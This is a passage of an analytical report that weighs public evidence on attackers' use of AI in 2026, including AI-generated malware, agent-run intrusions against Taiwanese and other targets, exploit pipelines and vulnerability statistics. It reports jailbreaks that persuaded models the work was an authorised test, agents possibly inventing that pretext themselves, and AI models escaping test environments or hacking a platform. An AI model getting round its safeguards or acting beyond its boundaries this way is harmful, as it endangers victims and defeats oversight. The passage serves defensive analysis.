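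The known case may also be unusual because its makers were careless. Code that a person edited, or that a model wrote in a plainer style, may show no sign of AI authorship. A collection of exploits identified by style would contain too many clumsy ones, so it would be a poor guide to how good AI-written exploits are.

### Scripts aimed at industrial controllers

In August 2026, five US agencies attributed another set of attack scripts to AI in a joint advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026). PLCs, or programmable logic controllers, are small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps. According to the agencies, attackers were looking for Siemens controllers in the United States that were poorly protected and reachable from the internet. They used AI-generated scripts, disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, to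 read and change data on the controllers. Their targets included the energy, water and manufacturing sectors.

The agencies do not explain how they concluded that AI had generated the scripts. They publish no code, describe no stylistic signs of AI, name no model and give no confidence level. They are more cautious about the attackers' purpose, which they say was "likely" reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption. NSA (2026) repeated the claim about AI in its press release, again without giving a reason.

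The agencies say the attackers used AI to rapidly produce new versions of their exploit code. To know that, the agencies would presumably need several versions of the code or some record of how the attackers made it, which suggests they relied on more than the look of a single script. Intelligence agencies often have evidence they can't publish, so the conclusion may be well founded. But while Google listed the features that persuaded it, the advisory doesn't give readers the evidence to check its conclusion.

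The same caution applies to the agencies' statement that AI dramatically reduces the skill and time needed to attack industrial equipment. The agencies do not compare these attackers with others working without AI. They report that the attackers used public information about known weaknesses and an open-source library, and that some controllers had only default or minimal password protection. A competent programmer could probably have written similar scripts without a model, though perhaps more slowly.

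In an email quoted in Smart Industry's *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs*, Siemens also said the advisory described no new vulnerabilities in its controllers. The company said attackers were using new techniques against devices that might be misconfigured or insecurely run, and a spokesman confirmed that these techniques included, at least in part, the reported use of AI-generated code. Siemens has an interest in blaming how customers set up its products, but the agencies' description largely matches its account.

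The advisory warns that attacks on poorly protected controllers could stop production, break equipment or endanger workers, but it describes no case in which this happened. It does report that the attackers changed data on controllers, which is more serious than scanning for them and suggests that they got into at least some devices. The agencies don't say how many. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, likewise summarises the activity as mainly reconnaissance, development and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. On the four-grade scale, the attackers appear to have gained access without causing known harm.

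The advisory also does not identify the attackers. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, called them "unidentified", so the word "cybercriminals" in Smart Industry's headline goes further than the evidence. A hostile state would have at least as much reason to prepare to disrupt infrastructure as a gang looking for money.

### Malware that consults a model or contains its code

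Some malware contacts a language model while it runs, so analysts can confirm that AI is involved from the built-in prompt and the service that receives it, without guessing from the code's style. They often can't establish whether anyone has used the malware on a real victim. PROMPTFLUX, which Google identified in June 2025, queries Gemini for new versions of its own code that antivirus programs might not recognise. One variant was meant to do this every hour. But in some samples the developer had switched off unfinished features, including the one that updates the malware, and Google judged that PROMPTFLUX could not yet compromise a device or network. HONESTCUE, which appeared that September, queries Gemini for code that downloads and launches a second piece of malware. It runs that code in memory, leaving no file of it on the disk for a scanner to find. Google thought that one person or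 a small group was probably still testing the idea. Both families were therefore experimental, unlike PROMPTSTEAL, which queried Alibaba's Qwen model during APT28's operations against Ukraine.

PROMPTSPY, the Android malware that turns Gemini's answers into taps and swipes, is harder to classify. The security company ESET, which discovered it, found signs of a for-profit campaign aimed mainly at people in Argentina, but had not seen the malware in its own telemetry and said it might be a proof of concept. ESET found that the malware used Gemini only to work out how to keep the malicious app pinned in the phone's list of recent apps, a relatively minor part of the code. Google later found that the module could accept other goals and presented it as a sign of a shift towards autonomous attacks. This flexibility is evidence of the designers' intent, but it does not show what PROMPTSPY has done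 to victims.

Google saw suspected Russia-linked attackers use CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM against organisations in Ukraine, but AI's role in writing the malware is inferred. Both contain a lot of harmless code that seems to be there to hide the malicious part. Comments in CANFAIL describe certain blocks of code as unused, which Google takes as a sign that the attacker asked a model for filler. The inference is strong, because a person adding filler to hide malicious code has little reason to label it as unused. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times, which is odd but weaker evidence of AI, since a simple conventional program could also produce repetitive filler.

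Unmitigated Risk argues from these two families that the typical marks of AI writing have become camouflage, so detection methods that rely on them will start to miss attacks. But recognising AI-written code is different from recognising malware. CANFAIL's comments made AI's involvement easier to see, even if the filler around them made the code look less dangerous. A scanner that treated tidy, heavily commented code as suspicious would raise false alarms about code from the many honest programmers who use AI. Defenders still have to examine what a program does to decide whether it is malicious.

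## Campaigns reconstructed from attackers' servers and victims' networks

Investigators can often learn from files on an attacker's exposed server who chose the victims and what happened once an attack began, which malicious code rarely reveals. They can then check the files against records from the victim's network.

Four campaigns reported in the second half of 2026 provide much of the public evidence on how attackers' agents behave in real intrusions. Unit 42, Google, the Israeli AI company Dream and the security company Sysdig each investigated one.

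| Campaign | Investigator | What the AI agents achieved | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| knaithe | Unit 42 | No break-ins | OpenAI, on one point |
| Taiwanese government | Dream | 85 accounts and over 2,564 records, by Dream's count | Taiwan's digital ministry, on the attack itself |
| JADEPUFFER | Sysdig | A break-in followed by database extortion | None known |
| exploit_agent | Google | Unclear, though the server held stolen data | None known |

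### The agent that exposed its owner's files

The operator known as knaithe, or KnYuan, is a Chinese speaker whom Unit 42 places in Zhuhai, in southern China. The operator ran an agent built from the open-source framework Hermes Agent and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and sent it orders through Telegram. In response to one order, the agent started a file server from the operator's home directory instead of a separate folder. This put the whole workspace online, including access keys, exploit scripts, target lists and logs of the agent's sessions.

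The operator, who was more careful elsewhere, might well have avoided the agent's mistake. Unit 42 found that this person had emptied exploit folders after use and limited what OpenAI's programming tool Codex stored on the machine.

The operator chose the tools and set the initial task. Unit 42 recovered no further human input from the session it reconstructed, from 7 May 2026. The agent began with Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and found 84 installations. Its attack failed because the systems lacked the settings the exploit required, and it gave up on Langflow as too small a target. It then compared how widely ten families of software were installed and searched GitHub for popular published exploits. It settled on n8n, a program for automating office tasks, because one of n8n's flaws had the maximum severity score and 258 GitHub users had bookmarked the exploit for it.

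The number of possible victims then fell quickly:

1. The agent found 25,209 n8n systems in China that were visible from the internet.
2. It sampled about 100 of them.
3. It probed about 40 to see which version they ran, and most did not respond.
4. Three were running vulnerable versions.
5. It broke into none.

The exploit worked only on systems with a certain kind of form that anyone could use without logging in. One of the three vulnerable systems had forms, but those forms all required a login. The recovered log ends after the agent had checked more than 50 other systems without finding a suitable form.

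The same operator did much better working by hand. Unit 42 confirmed that the manual attacks took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 systems. The operator also targeted a government body in Malaysia repeatedly over several days, hiding the source of the later attempts. Unit 42 counted more than 460 targets across both kinds of attack, but there may have been more victims because the operator had deleted another list of targets before the investigators arrived.

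The "manual" attacks may still have involved AI. The operator had given Codex full access to the folders used for developing exploits, and Unit 42 considers the overlap between those folders and the successful attacks "notable". Because the conversations were not on the server, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether Codex helped. The safest comparison is therefore between attacks that a person directed and attacks that an agent directed.

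### Is the autonomous method viable?

Unit 42 concludes that autonomous attacks of this kind are "operationally viable" and that the agent failed by a narrow margin. The first claim is true in the limited sense that the agent researched flaws, obtained exploits, tried them and changed its target when one failed, all apparently from a single order. But the log contains no successful break-in, so it isn't evidence that the method can break into other people's systems.

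The claim that the attacks failed narrowly is harder to defend. Unit 42 argues that they would have worked on targets with weaker settings, but the same is true of most failed attacks. The agent also had the exploit's code before it started looking for victims and seems to have noticed the login problem only afterwards, which looks more like poor judgment than bad luck.

However, the sample is too small to show that the method can't work. With no successes in *n* random trials, the highest success rate still reasonably compatible with the result is about 3 ÷ *n*. For 100 systems that is 3%, or roughly 750 of the 25,209. The actual limit is higher, because most of the systems the agent probed never answered and nobody knows how it picked its sample.

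Unit 42 also says that the agent did hundreds of hours of manual targeting work in minutes. That estimate seems too high for comparing ten product families and checking about 40 addresses, especially since ordinary scanning programs can also check versions quickly. The agent probably saved its owner some hours of reading, but it then worked on a target it couldn't break into.

The manual attacks suggest that, in May 2026, this operator was better than the agent at choosing attacks that would work. The comparison was not controlled, since the manual attacks used different flaws against different systems.

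OpenAI told Unit 42 that, before Unit 42 shared any information, its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules and its systems had disabled an account it believes is linked to the campaign. This supports the finding that the operator tried OpenAI's models, but it is not evidence of what the DeepSeek agent did. Unit 42 thinks the controls on Western models probably pushed the operator towards a more permissive one. The evidence for this is thin for Anthropic's Claude Code, because the operator's ten recorded entries only set up and tested the connection.

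### The intrusion into Taiwanese government systems

The most serious of the four campaigns took place between 1 and 4 July 2026. Dream published its analysis on 12 August, and Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed an attack the next day. Exploring ChatGPT, a newsletter summarising Dream's research, reported that Dream had recovered the attackers' workspace, which contained 1,395 files documenting 12 waves of attack. The attackers had labelled their AI sub-agents A to Q. OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack* describes up to eight working at once, finding weaknesses, attacking systems, and evaluating the results to improve the next attempt.

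According to Dream, the agents mapped 21 connected government systems, took over 85 accounts and extracted at least 2,564 personnel records. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) also reported Dream's finding that the attack spread to a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

The ministry has confirmed much less:

| Question | The ministry | Dream |
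|---|---|---|
| Was there an attack? | Yes, in July, from overseas | Yes, over four days |
| Were AI agents involved? | Yes, alongside conventional methods | Yes, with little human direction |
| What did the attackers take? | No figures | 85 accounts and at least 2,564 records |
| How did it end? | The affected bodies "handled" it | The attackers had set up lasting access |
| Who did it? | Hackers based overseas | A Chinese-language operator, with no group named |

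Some coverage blurs this division. *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, an analysis by Tenable, which sells tools for managing security weaknesses, says the ministry confirmed the numbers of systems, accounts and records. But *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), a news report that quotes the ministry's statement, attributes those numbers to Dream.

The ministry's confirmation is still valuable because the ministry had its own evidence. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026), its monitoring units had noticed unusual activity in July, before Dream published anything. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) notes that the public statement came later, after a Financial Times article. AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*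 (2026) reports the ministry's remark that the affected bodies had successfully "handled" the incident. That could describe stopping an attack early or cleaning up a serious breach, so the remark neither supports nor contradicts Dream's figures.

Some of those figures are also easier to check than others. If the stolen records were in the workspace, Dream could count them. An agent's log entry that a password worked is weaker evidence, because an agent can be wrong about its own success, as Claude sometimes was in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The ministry's login records could show whether the passwords worked, but it has not released them.

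### How much the agents decided in Taiwan

Tenable, drawing on Dream's analysis, describes in detail how the work was divided. The attackers started from one government portal. The agents used public information from its login system to find the other systems behind it, guessed weak passwords and searched public sources for methods. In what Dream called a fully autonomous decision, the agents followed a link to the documentation for the national login system, then downloaded two sample programs and looked for flaws in them.

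This behaviour is impressive, but it contributed little to the break-in. Dream did not confirm any exploit that came from the sample programs. The agents got in through weak passwords and server flaws that standard testing could have found.

Kevin Surace, chief executive of the security company TokenCore, called the operation "near-autonomous rather than completely independent" in a comment that Tenable quotes. He said that people had selected the targets, set the objectives, assembled the software and reportedly persuaded the underlying model that the work was an authorised security test. Tenable also uses the term "near-autonomous" but says elsewhere that the agents themselves came up with the false claim of authorisation. An agent that invents an excuse to get around its own safety rules would be much more worrying than an attacker who lies to a model, which is an ordinary jailbreak.

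The ministry's description of a "hybrid approach" is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the attack was fully autonomous. Kenny Huang, chairman of the Taiwan Network Information Center, believed this was the first disclosed fully automated attack against a government. Even if the attack is described only as "near-autonomous", it may not be the first, because the attackers in Anthropic's earlier case also targeted government agencies.

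There is less evidence about who was responsible. Dream found that the operators' notes were in Simplified Chinese, the standard script in mainland China. It found that the stolen data was in Traditional Chinese, but this doesn't help identify the attackers, since Taiwan's government writes in that script. According to Tenable, the choice of targets is also consistent with China's known intelligence interests. Tenable considers a contractor close to the state or a "patriotic hacker" the most likely explanation, followed closely by the state itself, and does not rule out an attempt to frame China. It acknowledges that only Dream has published an analysis of the files.

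A campaign against the Mexican government is better corroborated than the Taiwan case. The security company Trend Micro used leaked conversations to trace how a group using an AI agent compromised six government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. A news report described an operation with the same details, and Trend Micro then used technical traces published in a fuller report to confirm that it was the same group. The reports may share some source material, but outside investigators were able to compare traces, which nobody has done publicly for the Taiwan case.

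### JADEPUFFER and the 31-second correction

Sysdig's case is an extortion campaign it calls JADEPUFFER. According to Tenable, an AI agent got in through a known flaw in Langflow and then extorted the owner of a database. Knaithe's agent had failed against a different Langflow flaw. The two results show how much an agent's success can depend on the particular flaw and the target's settings.

The agent tried to insert a login credential but failed. It worked out that the system running its code was missing a piece of software, then issued a corrected series of steps. The whole correction took 31 seconds.

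When an attacker quickly responds to an error with several new steps that address its cause, that is fairly good evidence that a model was directing the attack at that moment. A person could solve the same problem but would probably need longer to read the error, work out the cause and write the steps. A conventional script could respond faster, but only if its author had foreseen the error. This timing is also harder to fake or misread than the style of a script.

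One correction doesn't show how well the agent adapted overall, because Tenable doesn't say how many errors the agent met or how many it failed to fix. Tenable also doesn't say how many organisations the attackers extorted, whether any of them paid, or which decisions people made. Someone must have wanted the money and arranged a way to receive it, but the agent may have done everything between the break-in and the demand.

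The 31 seconds measure how quickly an agent recovered from one mistake after it had entered a system. They do not measure how soon attackers find a new weakness or how long an intruder needs to do serious damage, so Tenable goes too far in arguing from this case that defenders now have almost no time to respond. Defenders should still expect fewer pauses between an agent's actions than between a person's, so a response that depends on someone reading an alert the next morning will often be too late.

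Tenable says it was tracking JADEPUFFER before the other two campaigns became public, but it relies on Sysdig for the 31-second correction, so it adds little independent support for that detail.

### A system that turned fixes into attacks

In November 2026, Google described exploit_agent, a system it found on an exposed server used to prepare attacks. Riley (2026) reported in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that the system was connected to several leading commercial models and to others running locally. It continually checked popular web applications for new fixes, drafted exploits from the code changes and launched them automatically.

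People built the system, supplied the accounts for the models and probably chose the kind of victim. Data on the server suggested the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The AI determined which code change fixed a security problem, how to exploit the old version and, it seems, when to try.

Google's central claim is that attackers had automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation "without a human in the loop for the first time". Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, goes further and describes an operation with no human at any stage of the intrusion. Google's claim covers only finding and exploiting a flaw, not what an intruder does after getting in. "Discovery" is also too strong a word for work on n-days, which are flaws that someone else had already found.

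The server held data stolen from victims, but it is unclear whether the AI system helped steal it. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords and for installing web shells, small programs that let an intruder control a website's server remotely. Another script removed web shells left by rival attackers. The operator could have stolen the data through password guessing or web shells, both older methods. Riley and Otto both mention the data and the AI system together, but neither establishes that the system was used to obtain the data. Google has not disclosed how many organisations the system breached.

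One of the server's files also contained a comment describing exploit_agent as a "pilot", which suggests that the system was new (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). A pilot can still harm people, but a single pilot is weak evidence for general claims about how attackers now work.

Google named no group or state. The evidence that the operators speak Russian is the Russian comments in the files, including an instruction to enter the access keys "right here, not in the chat". That sounds like something an AI assistant would tell a user, so a model may have written the file. If so, the comment would still suggest a Russian-speaking user, since assistants usually reply in the language of the request, but it would not be a sample of the operator's own writing.

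No other investigator appears to have confirmed the case, though the method is plausible. Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to apply models to known flaws than to hunt for zero-days, because a fix narrows the code the model has to examine. Events in August 2026 support this. Within a day of the disclosure of two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software, the security company Huntress and other researchers had used models to produce working exploits. Riley also described a campaign four days after the disclosure that hit hundreds of organisations and probably used AI-written exploits. But attackers had been exploiting both flaws before the disclosure, so people who already knew about them did not need a model to work from a published fix.

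### CAIRN and PentAGI

Other attackers have adapted software made for penetration testing, in which an organisation pays specialists to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. CAIRN, an open-source framework that coordinates AI agents, can be used for this work. Snorre, who works for the security company NorForge, read that another security company had found CAIRN on a criminal's server, and then searched the internet for CAIRN control panels. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) reports more than 20 open panels that were probably in malicious use and many that seemed to belong to legitimate testers.

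The panels show unusually clearly how the user and the agents divide decisions. The user sets a starting point and a goal. The agents then post what they have found and what they plan to try next on a shared board that every other agent can read, and the user can add hints as they work. A person can therefore leave the agents alone for most of an attack and still help when they get stuck, which makes it hard to call the attack simply "autonomous".

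Snorre linked 14 of the panels to one Chinese-language operation with more than 1,100 attack projects, mostly against organisations in the United States, Japan and Australia. The operation seems to have sought lasting access to online shops and their payment systems. The operators gave the agents lists of shops filtered by number of visitors and whether they accepted orders. So people, or simpler programs they had written, chose the victims before the agents looked for a way in.

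The 1,100 projects are a count of attempts, not victims. According to the panel, the agents in one project reached their goal by planting a web shell on a major American retailer's site. That result comes from the attackers' own software, but a web shell is easier to verify than an agent's general claim of success.

Google saw CAIRN during an actual intrusion in the American aerospace sector. It also saw another attacker use a customised version of PentAGI, a similar framework, to scan a wide range of organisations in Asia between late August and early October, though the scans are evidence only of attempted intrusions.

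The FBI has provided separate evidence that attackers use such frameworks. Markovic reported that a bureau alert of 13 November described attackers using ARTEX, another penetration-testing tool, since at least August. The targets included banks and other financial firms, government bodies, and healthcare and energy organisations. An alert does not measure how often the attacks worked, but it makes it unlikely that the pattern is just one company's interpretation of its own data.

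### Tenable's seven incidents

Tenable groups the Taiwan intrusion, knaithe and JADEPUFFER into what it calls a cluster of seven confirmed incidents between November 2025 and August 2026. A reader might take this to mean seven attacks by criminals or spies using AI agents, but the total has three parts:

- three campaigns that Tenable names
- three early cases from the first half of 2026 that it doesn't name
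- one AI model that escaped from its test environment during legitimate safety work

Nobody sent the escaped model to attack a victim. Such escapes are failures by AI developers to contain their own systems. They can be serious, and Otto mentions a separate incident in the summer of 2026 in which an OpenAI agent hacked the development platform Hugging Face. A rise in escapes would be a reason to improve test environments, but it would not be evidence of how many attackers use agents.

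Tenable groups escapes and attacks together because, it says, an AI system acted outside the boundaries its operators intended in every case. This is true of an escape but not of the attacks. Knaithe's agent tried to break into computers because its operator wanted it to. Elsewhere Tenable refers to the boundaries the *developers* intended, which better describes a commercial model that an attacker has tricked. But it still fits poorly with Hermes Agent, which Unit 42 says has no built-in safety layer.

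The three unnamed cases also have no sources, so outsiders can't check them or tell whether other companies have reported the same incidents. That leaves only three of the six attacks in the total that outsiders can examine, and knaithe's agent did not break into anything.

Tenable's comparison of the named attackers is more useful than its count. Tenable judges that their methods were mostly familiar and notes that knaithe and the Taiwan operator, who have no known connection, used the same open-source framework. This is reasonable evidence that people working separately can now assemble such systems, but weaker evidence for Tenable's claim that the barrier to this kind of attack has collapsed, because only one of the two broke into a target by leaving the work to agents.

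### The attackers whom investigators find

Several smaller cases, like the exposed servers and panels already described, involve systems that someone failed to secure. VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* describes one operator who ran 66 AI-driven operations in 16 days and reached 48 systems, all documented on a single open server. Antipov (2026) reported in the Russian news article *Нейросеть с доступом ко всему* that specialists had reconstructed an attack on a Thai government body from 585 files on a server in Hong Kong.

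This way of finding cases overrepresents careless attackers. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of 1,000 attackers leave a server open, and that investigators find half of those 100 but only 2% of the others. The known cases would then include 50 careless attackers and 18 careful ones, so careless attackers would make up almost three-quarters of known cases but only a tenth of all attackers. A large difference in the chance of discovery will always skew the known cases in this way.

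Snorre saw no obvious state-sponsored activity on the CAIRN panels, but notes that such attackers presumably know how to secure a dashboard. Their absence from the panels is therefore not evidence that they avoid AI agents. Google has found a China-linked group building its own automated framework, probably for espionage, and Anthropic found a state-sponsored group through account records rather than an open server.

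Attackers' carelessness with their own servers is also a poor measure of their skill at breaking into other people's systems. The largest operation that Snorre found was both badly secured and highly organised. More careful attackers don't necessarily get better results from their agents, because they may supervise the agents more closely and so give them less freedom.

Attackers who rely heavily on agents may also be easier to find than those who don't. Unit 42 points out that knaithe's agent caused the exposure and left records that manual work would not have produced. The share of agent-driven cases among exposed servers could therefore overstate their share of all attacks.

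Evidence from victims' networks has a similar weakness. According to Markovic, Google says that current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces in traffic and code that help defenders detect them. A quieter agent, or a person who uses a model only for advice, would be harder to notice, and it would be much harder to tell that AI was involved.

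## Counts of vulnerabilities, exploitation and breaches

Exposed servers show how particular attackers work, but not how common such attackers are. If AI is changing attacks on a large scale, the effect should eventually appear in totals that cover thousands of organisations. Companies and agencies publish totals for recorded software flaws, exploited flaws and reported breaches. Recorded flaws more than doubled in 2026, while known exploitation grew far more slowly in the first half of the year. None of these totals shows whether attackers used AI, so evidence of a link to AI has to come from elsewhere.

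### The surge in recorded vulnerabilities

VulnCheck, which tracks software flaws and sells data about them, counted 100,222 CVEs published in 2026 by 13 November. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, compares this with figures from the tracking site CVE.ICU, which had counted 97,664 by the next morning and 48,150 for all of 2025. Both 2026 counts were already more than double CVE.ICU's total for 2025.

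Forecasters had expected fewer CVEs. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) describes a mid-year forecast of about 66,000 from FIRST, an association of security response teams. By then, CVEs were appearing at a rate more than 46% above FIRST's original forecast, and the pace soon increased again. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerability data, listed 57,883 CVEs by the end of August. If it counts CVEs the same way as CVE.ICU, about 16,000 a month appeared between then and mid-November.

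A CVE number means that somebody found a flaw and an authorised organisation recorded it. A rise in CVEs doesn't mean that software has got worse, since the flaws may be years old, or that anyone has exploited them. Heaton (2026), in *Counting vulnerabilities tells you almost nothing about risk*, counted 15,006 recorded flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and found evidence that attackers had exploited 33 of them. FortiOS, the software on Fortinet's firewalls, had 284 recorded flaws, of which attackers had exploited 24. The exploited share was almost 40 times as high for FortiOS. Researchers examine the kernel constantly, and many of its flaws help only an intruder who already has some access, whereas firewalls are exposed to the internet. A rise made up mostly of flaws like the kernel's would add far less danger than its size suggests.

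### Whether defenders' own searching explains the rise

Nearly all CVEs come from researchers, software makers and defenders who have noticed an attack, because an attacker who finds a flaw has no reason to request a CVE number. A rise in the total therefore almost always means that these groups are reporting more. It is harder to establish how much of the rise is due to their use of AI.

KIberblick reported that Josh Bressers of VulnCheck said AI-assisted searching was driving "a majority of what we're seeing". Figures for individual suppliers support his claim. Garrity's analysis for VulnCheck, *The First CVE Wave* (2026), found that by mid-May the year's CVEs for Google's Chrome browser were up 563% and those for Apache and Mozilla had more than doubled. Carrier Management (2026) reported that Oracle fixed a record 1,449 flaws in its July update.

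In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model so they can find flaws before attackers do. A ProPublica investigation republished by Techdirt describes a recorded meeting at Microsoft, one of those organisations. According to a slide from the meeting, Mythos found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, in April alone. A manager said engineers were in "a mad dash" to catch up.

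Yet flaws publicly credited to AI make up a small share of the total. In *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) combined two lists of AI discoveries and counted 1,061 flaws, equal to about 3% of the CVEs published in the first half of the year. By November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) credited Anthropic with 442, or 0.5% of the year's CVEs. Both figures are minimums, because people who report flaws don't have to name their tools. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) also notes that Anthropic's public ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly fix in their own products.

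Some of the rise has nothing to do with AI. GitHub and VulnCheck have both been adding old flaws to the record, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026), and there is more software. Zero Day Clock adds that many more organisations can now issue CVE numbers. Submissions to the US government's vulnerability database rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and for most of that period models were not very good at finding flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

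These older causes can't easily account for the sudden change during 2026. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Greig's article in The Record about Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). AI-assisted searching by defenders and researchers is probably the main reason, but the evidence for this is the timing of the increase and software makers' accounts. To settle the question, CVE records would need to include how each flaw was found.

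The total may also keep rising regardless of what attackers do. Anthropic said in October that it had more than 29,000 candidate flaws in open-source software and that people had reviewed only about 6,000. VulnCheck reported that by 2 November Anthropic's ledger listed 37,966 findings, with 7,349 made public and 217 marked as fixed. Many of the others may be invalid or minor. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner and confirmed six, all of low severity. VulnCheck sells help in picking out the flaws that matter, so it profits from the view that most don't, but curl's maintainers made the decisions about those reports.

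### How many flaws attackers exploit

KIberblick, citing VulnCheck, gives the exploited share as a stable 1.4%, or 1,363 flaws so far in 2026. A stable share sounds reassuring, but if the total doubles, so does the number of exploited flaws:

- 2025: 48,150 × 1.4% = about 670
- 2026 to mid-November: 100,222 × 1.4% = about 1,400

But the share has not really been stable for that long. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) puts it at 1.9% in the first half of 2025. At that rate, 2025 would have had about 915 exploited flaws, and the 1,363 for 2026 would be about 50% more. Garrity traces the decline back to a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

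The word "share" is also misleading because VulnCheck divides the number of flaws it newly listed as exploited in a period, including flaws from earlier years, by the number of CVEs published in that period. Readers can work out both numbers from Garrity's percentages.

| | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVEs published | About 24,400 | About 35,400 | +45% |
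| Flaws newly listed as exploited | About 450 | 495 | +10% |
| Ratio | 1.8% | 1.4% | |

The ratio fell because publication grew faster than exploitation, which doesn't mean any particular flaw became safer. Zero Day Clock does not divide one count by the other, because changes in who may issue CVE numbers affect only the count of published vulnerabilities. The newer flaws also seem to be milder on average. Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) found that the proportion rated critical had roughly halved as the total grew.

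A better test of AI's effect is to follow new flaws from their publication date. Garrity found that attackers had exploited roughly 200 flaws from the first half of 2026 within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. The number barely changed even though there were many more flaws to exploit. It should have risen if attackers had been using AI to turn far more disclosures into quick attacks. The 2026 figure may still grow because evidence of exploitation often surfaces late, and it covers nothing after June.

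The autumn figures are less clear. Zero Day Clock, which combines several catalogues of exploited flaws, including VulnCheck's, had 674 new listings by the end of August, or about 84 a month. If KIberblick's figure of 1,363 is a count of the same thing, the monthly rate more than tripled over the next ten weeks. But KIberblick doesn't define its figure, and a catalogue can also grow because its editors add old cases. Treating the jump as real would be unwise until VulnCheck publishes its own account of the second half of the year.

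Google's count is much smaller than VulnCheck's but is also rising. Greig reported 141 exploited flaws between January and August, against 127 in the whole of 2025. At that pace, the full-year total would be about 210, an increase of two-thirds. The two counts differ in size partly because of who reports the flaws. A third of VulnCheck's listings in the first half of the year concerned content management systems, including many WordPress add-ons, and companies that specialise in protecting WordPress sites were among the first to report them.

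Google attributes the rise to attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws and says they are getting better at using AI to study fixes. The exploit_agent system is an example of this use of AI. But the figure of 141 counts flaws that attackers exploited, whether or not they used AI to build the exploits.

### What happens to flaws that AI finds

Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 AI-discovered flaws in Garrity's list, or 1.3%. Garrity concludes that AI-discovered flaws are no more likely to be exploited than others. The comparison is loose, because 1.3% is a true share of a fixed group, while the general rate of 1.4% mixes flaws of all ages. With only 14 cases, the underlying rate for AI-discovered flaws could also plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. Still, the result is evidence against the fear that AI mainly finds flaws that attackers rush to exploit.

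One serious exception was a flaw in BeyondTrust software that an AI research agent from Hacktron AI found autonomously. Greig reported that Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of its disclosure in February, and five more groups within seven days. Some of them stole data or installed further malware. AI helped these attackers indirectly, because they learned where to look from the disclosure of the flaw it had found, but they could have done the rest with or without AI.

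### Time from disclosure to exploitation

Garrity reports that the median time between a flaw's publication and its listing as exploited fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The median covers only exploited flaws, which are a small minority of all flaws. The share of these exploited on or before the day of publication also fell over the same period, from 28.9% to 23.4%. The median therefore fell because the other exploited flaws were listed sooner after publication.

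AI helping attackers to build exploits from published fixes would produce this pattern, but so could other things. When people publish many more flaws, the flaws available to attackers are younger on average, so the exploited ones will tend to be younger too. Better monitoring can also help people notice attacks sooner. The number of flaws exploited within 31 days stayed flat, which suggests that the fastest attackers had not become much more productive by June.

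According to KIberblick, the security company CrowdStrike found that when a demonstration exploit was publicly available, 88% of attacks began within 48 hours of its release. CrowdStrike measures from the release of working code, which may come long after the flaw's publication, and excludes attacks with no public code, so the figure doesn't mean that 88% of flaws are attacked within two days.

Counts of public exploits can also mislead, because some of the entries are fake. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 supposed exploits and write-ups by mid-August, 87% of the number for all of 2025. AI was increasing the volume, but often with fakes. The most common reason for rejecting an entry on GitHub was that it contained no exploit code.

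### Zero-days

Google defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers exploited before a fix was publicly available. This is slightly broader than a flaw unknown to the software's maker, because it includes flaws the maker knows about but has not yet fixed. Google warns that the counts in its yearly review can change as investigators discover past attacks.

For 2026, the nearest substitute is Garrity's count of flaws exploited on or before publication, which was about 116 in the first half of the year (23.4% of 495). If 2025 had about 915 exploited flaws, as estimated above, the same measure gives about 265 for that year, or about 130 per half-year. These rough numbers show no sign of an AI-driven wave of zero-days. Google similarly wrote that the rise in exploitation up to August did not come from "a flood of new zero-days".

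Both counts include only the attacks that defenders caught. Zero-days that AI discovered can't be separated from the rest in either count, so even a clear rise wouldn't show whether AI was the cause. A fall would be just as ambiguous, because defenders who use AI to fix flaws early leave attackers fewer to find, and this could hide an increase in attackers' own use of AI.

### Decoys and the share of attacks by AI agents

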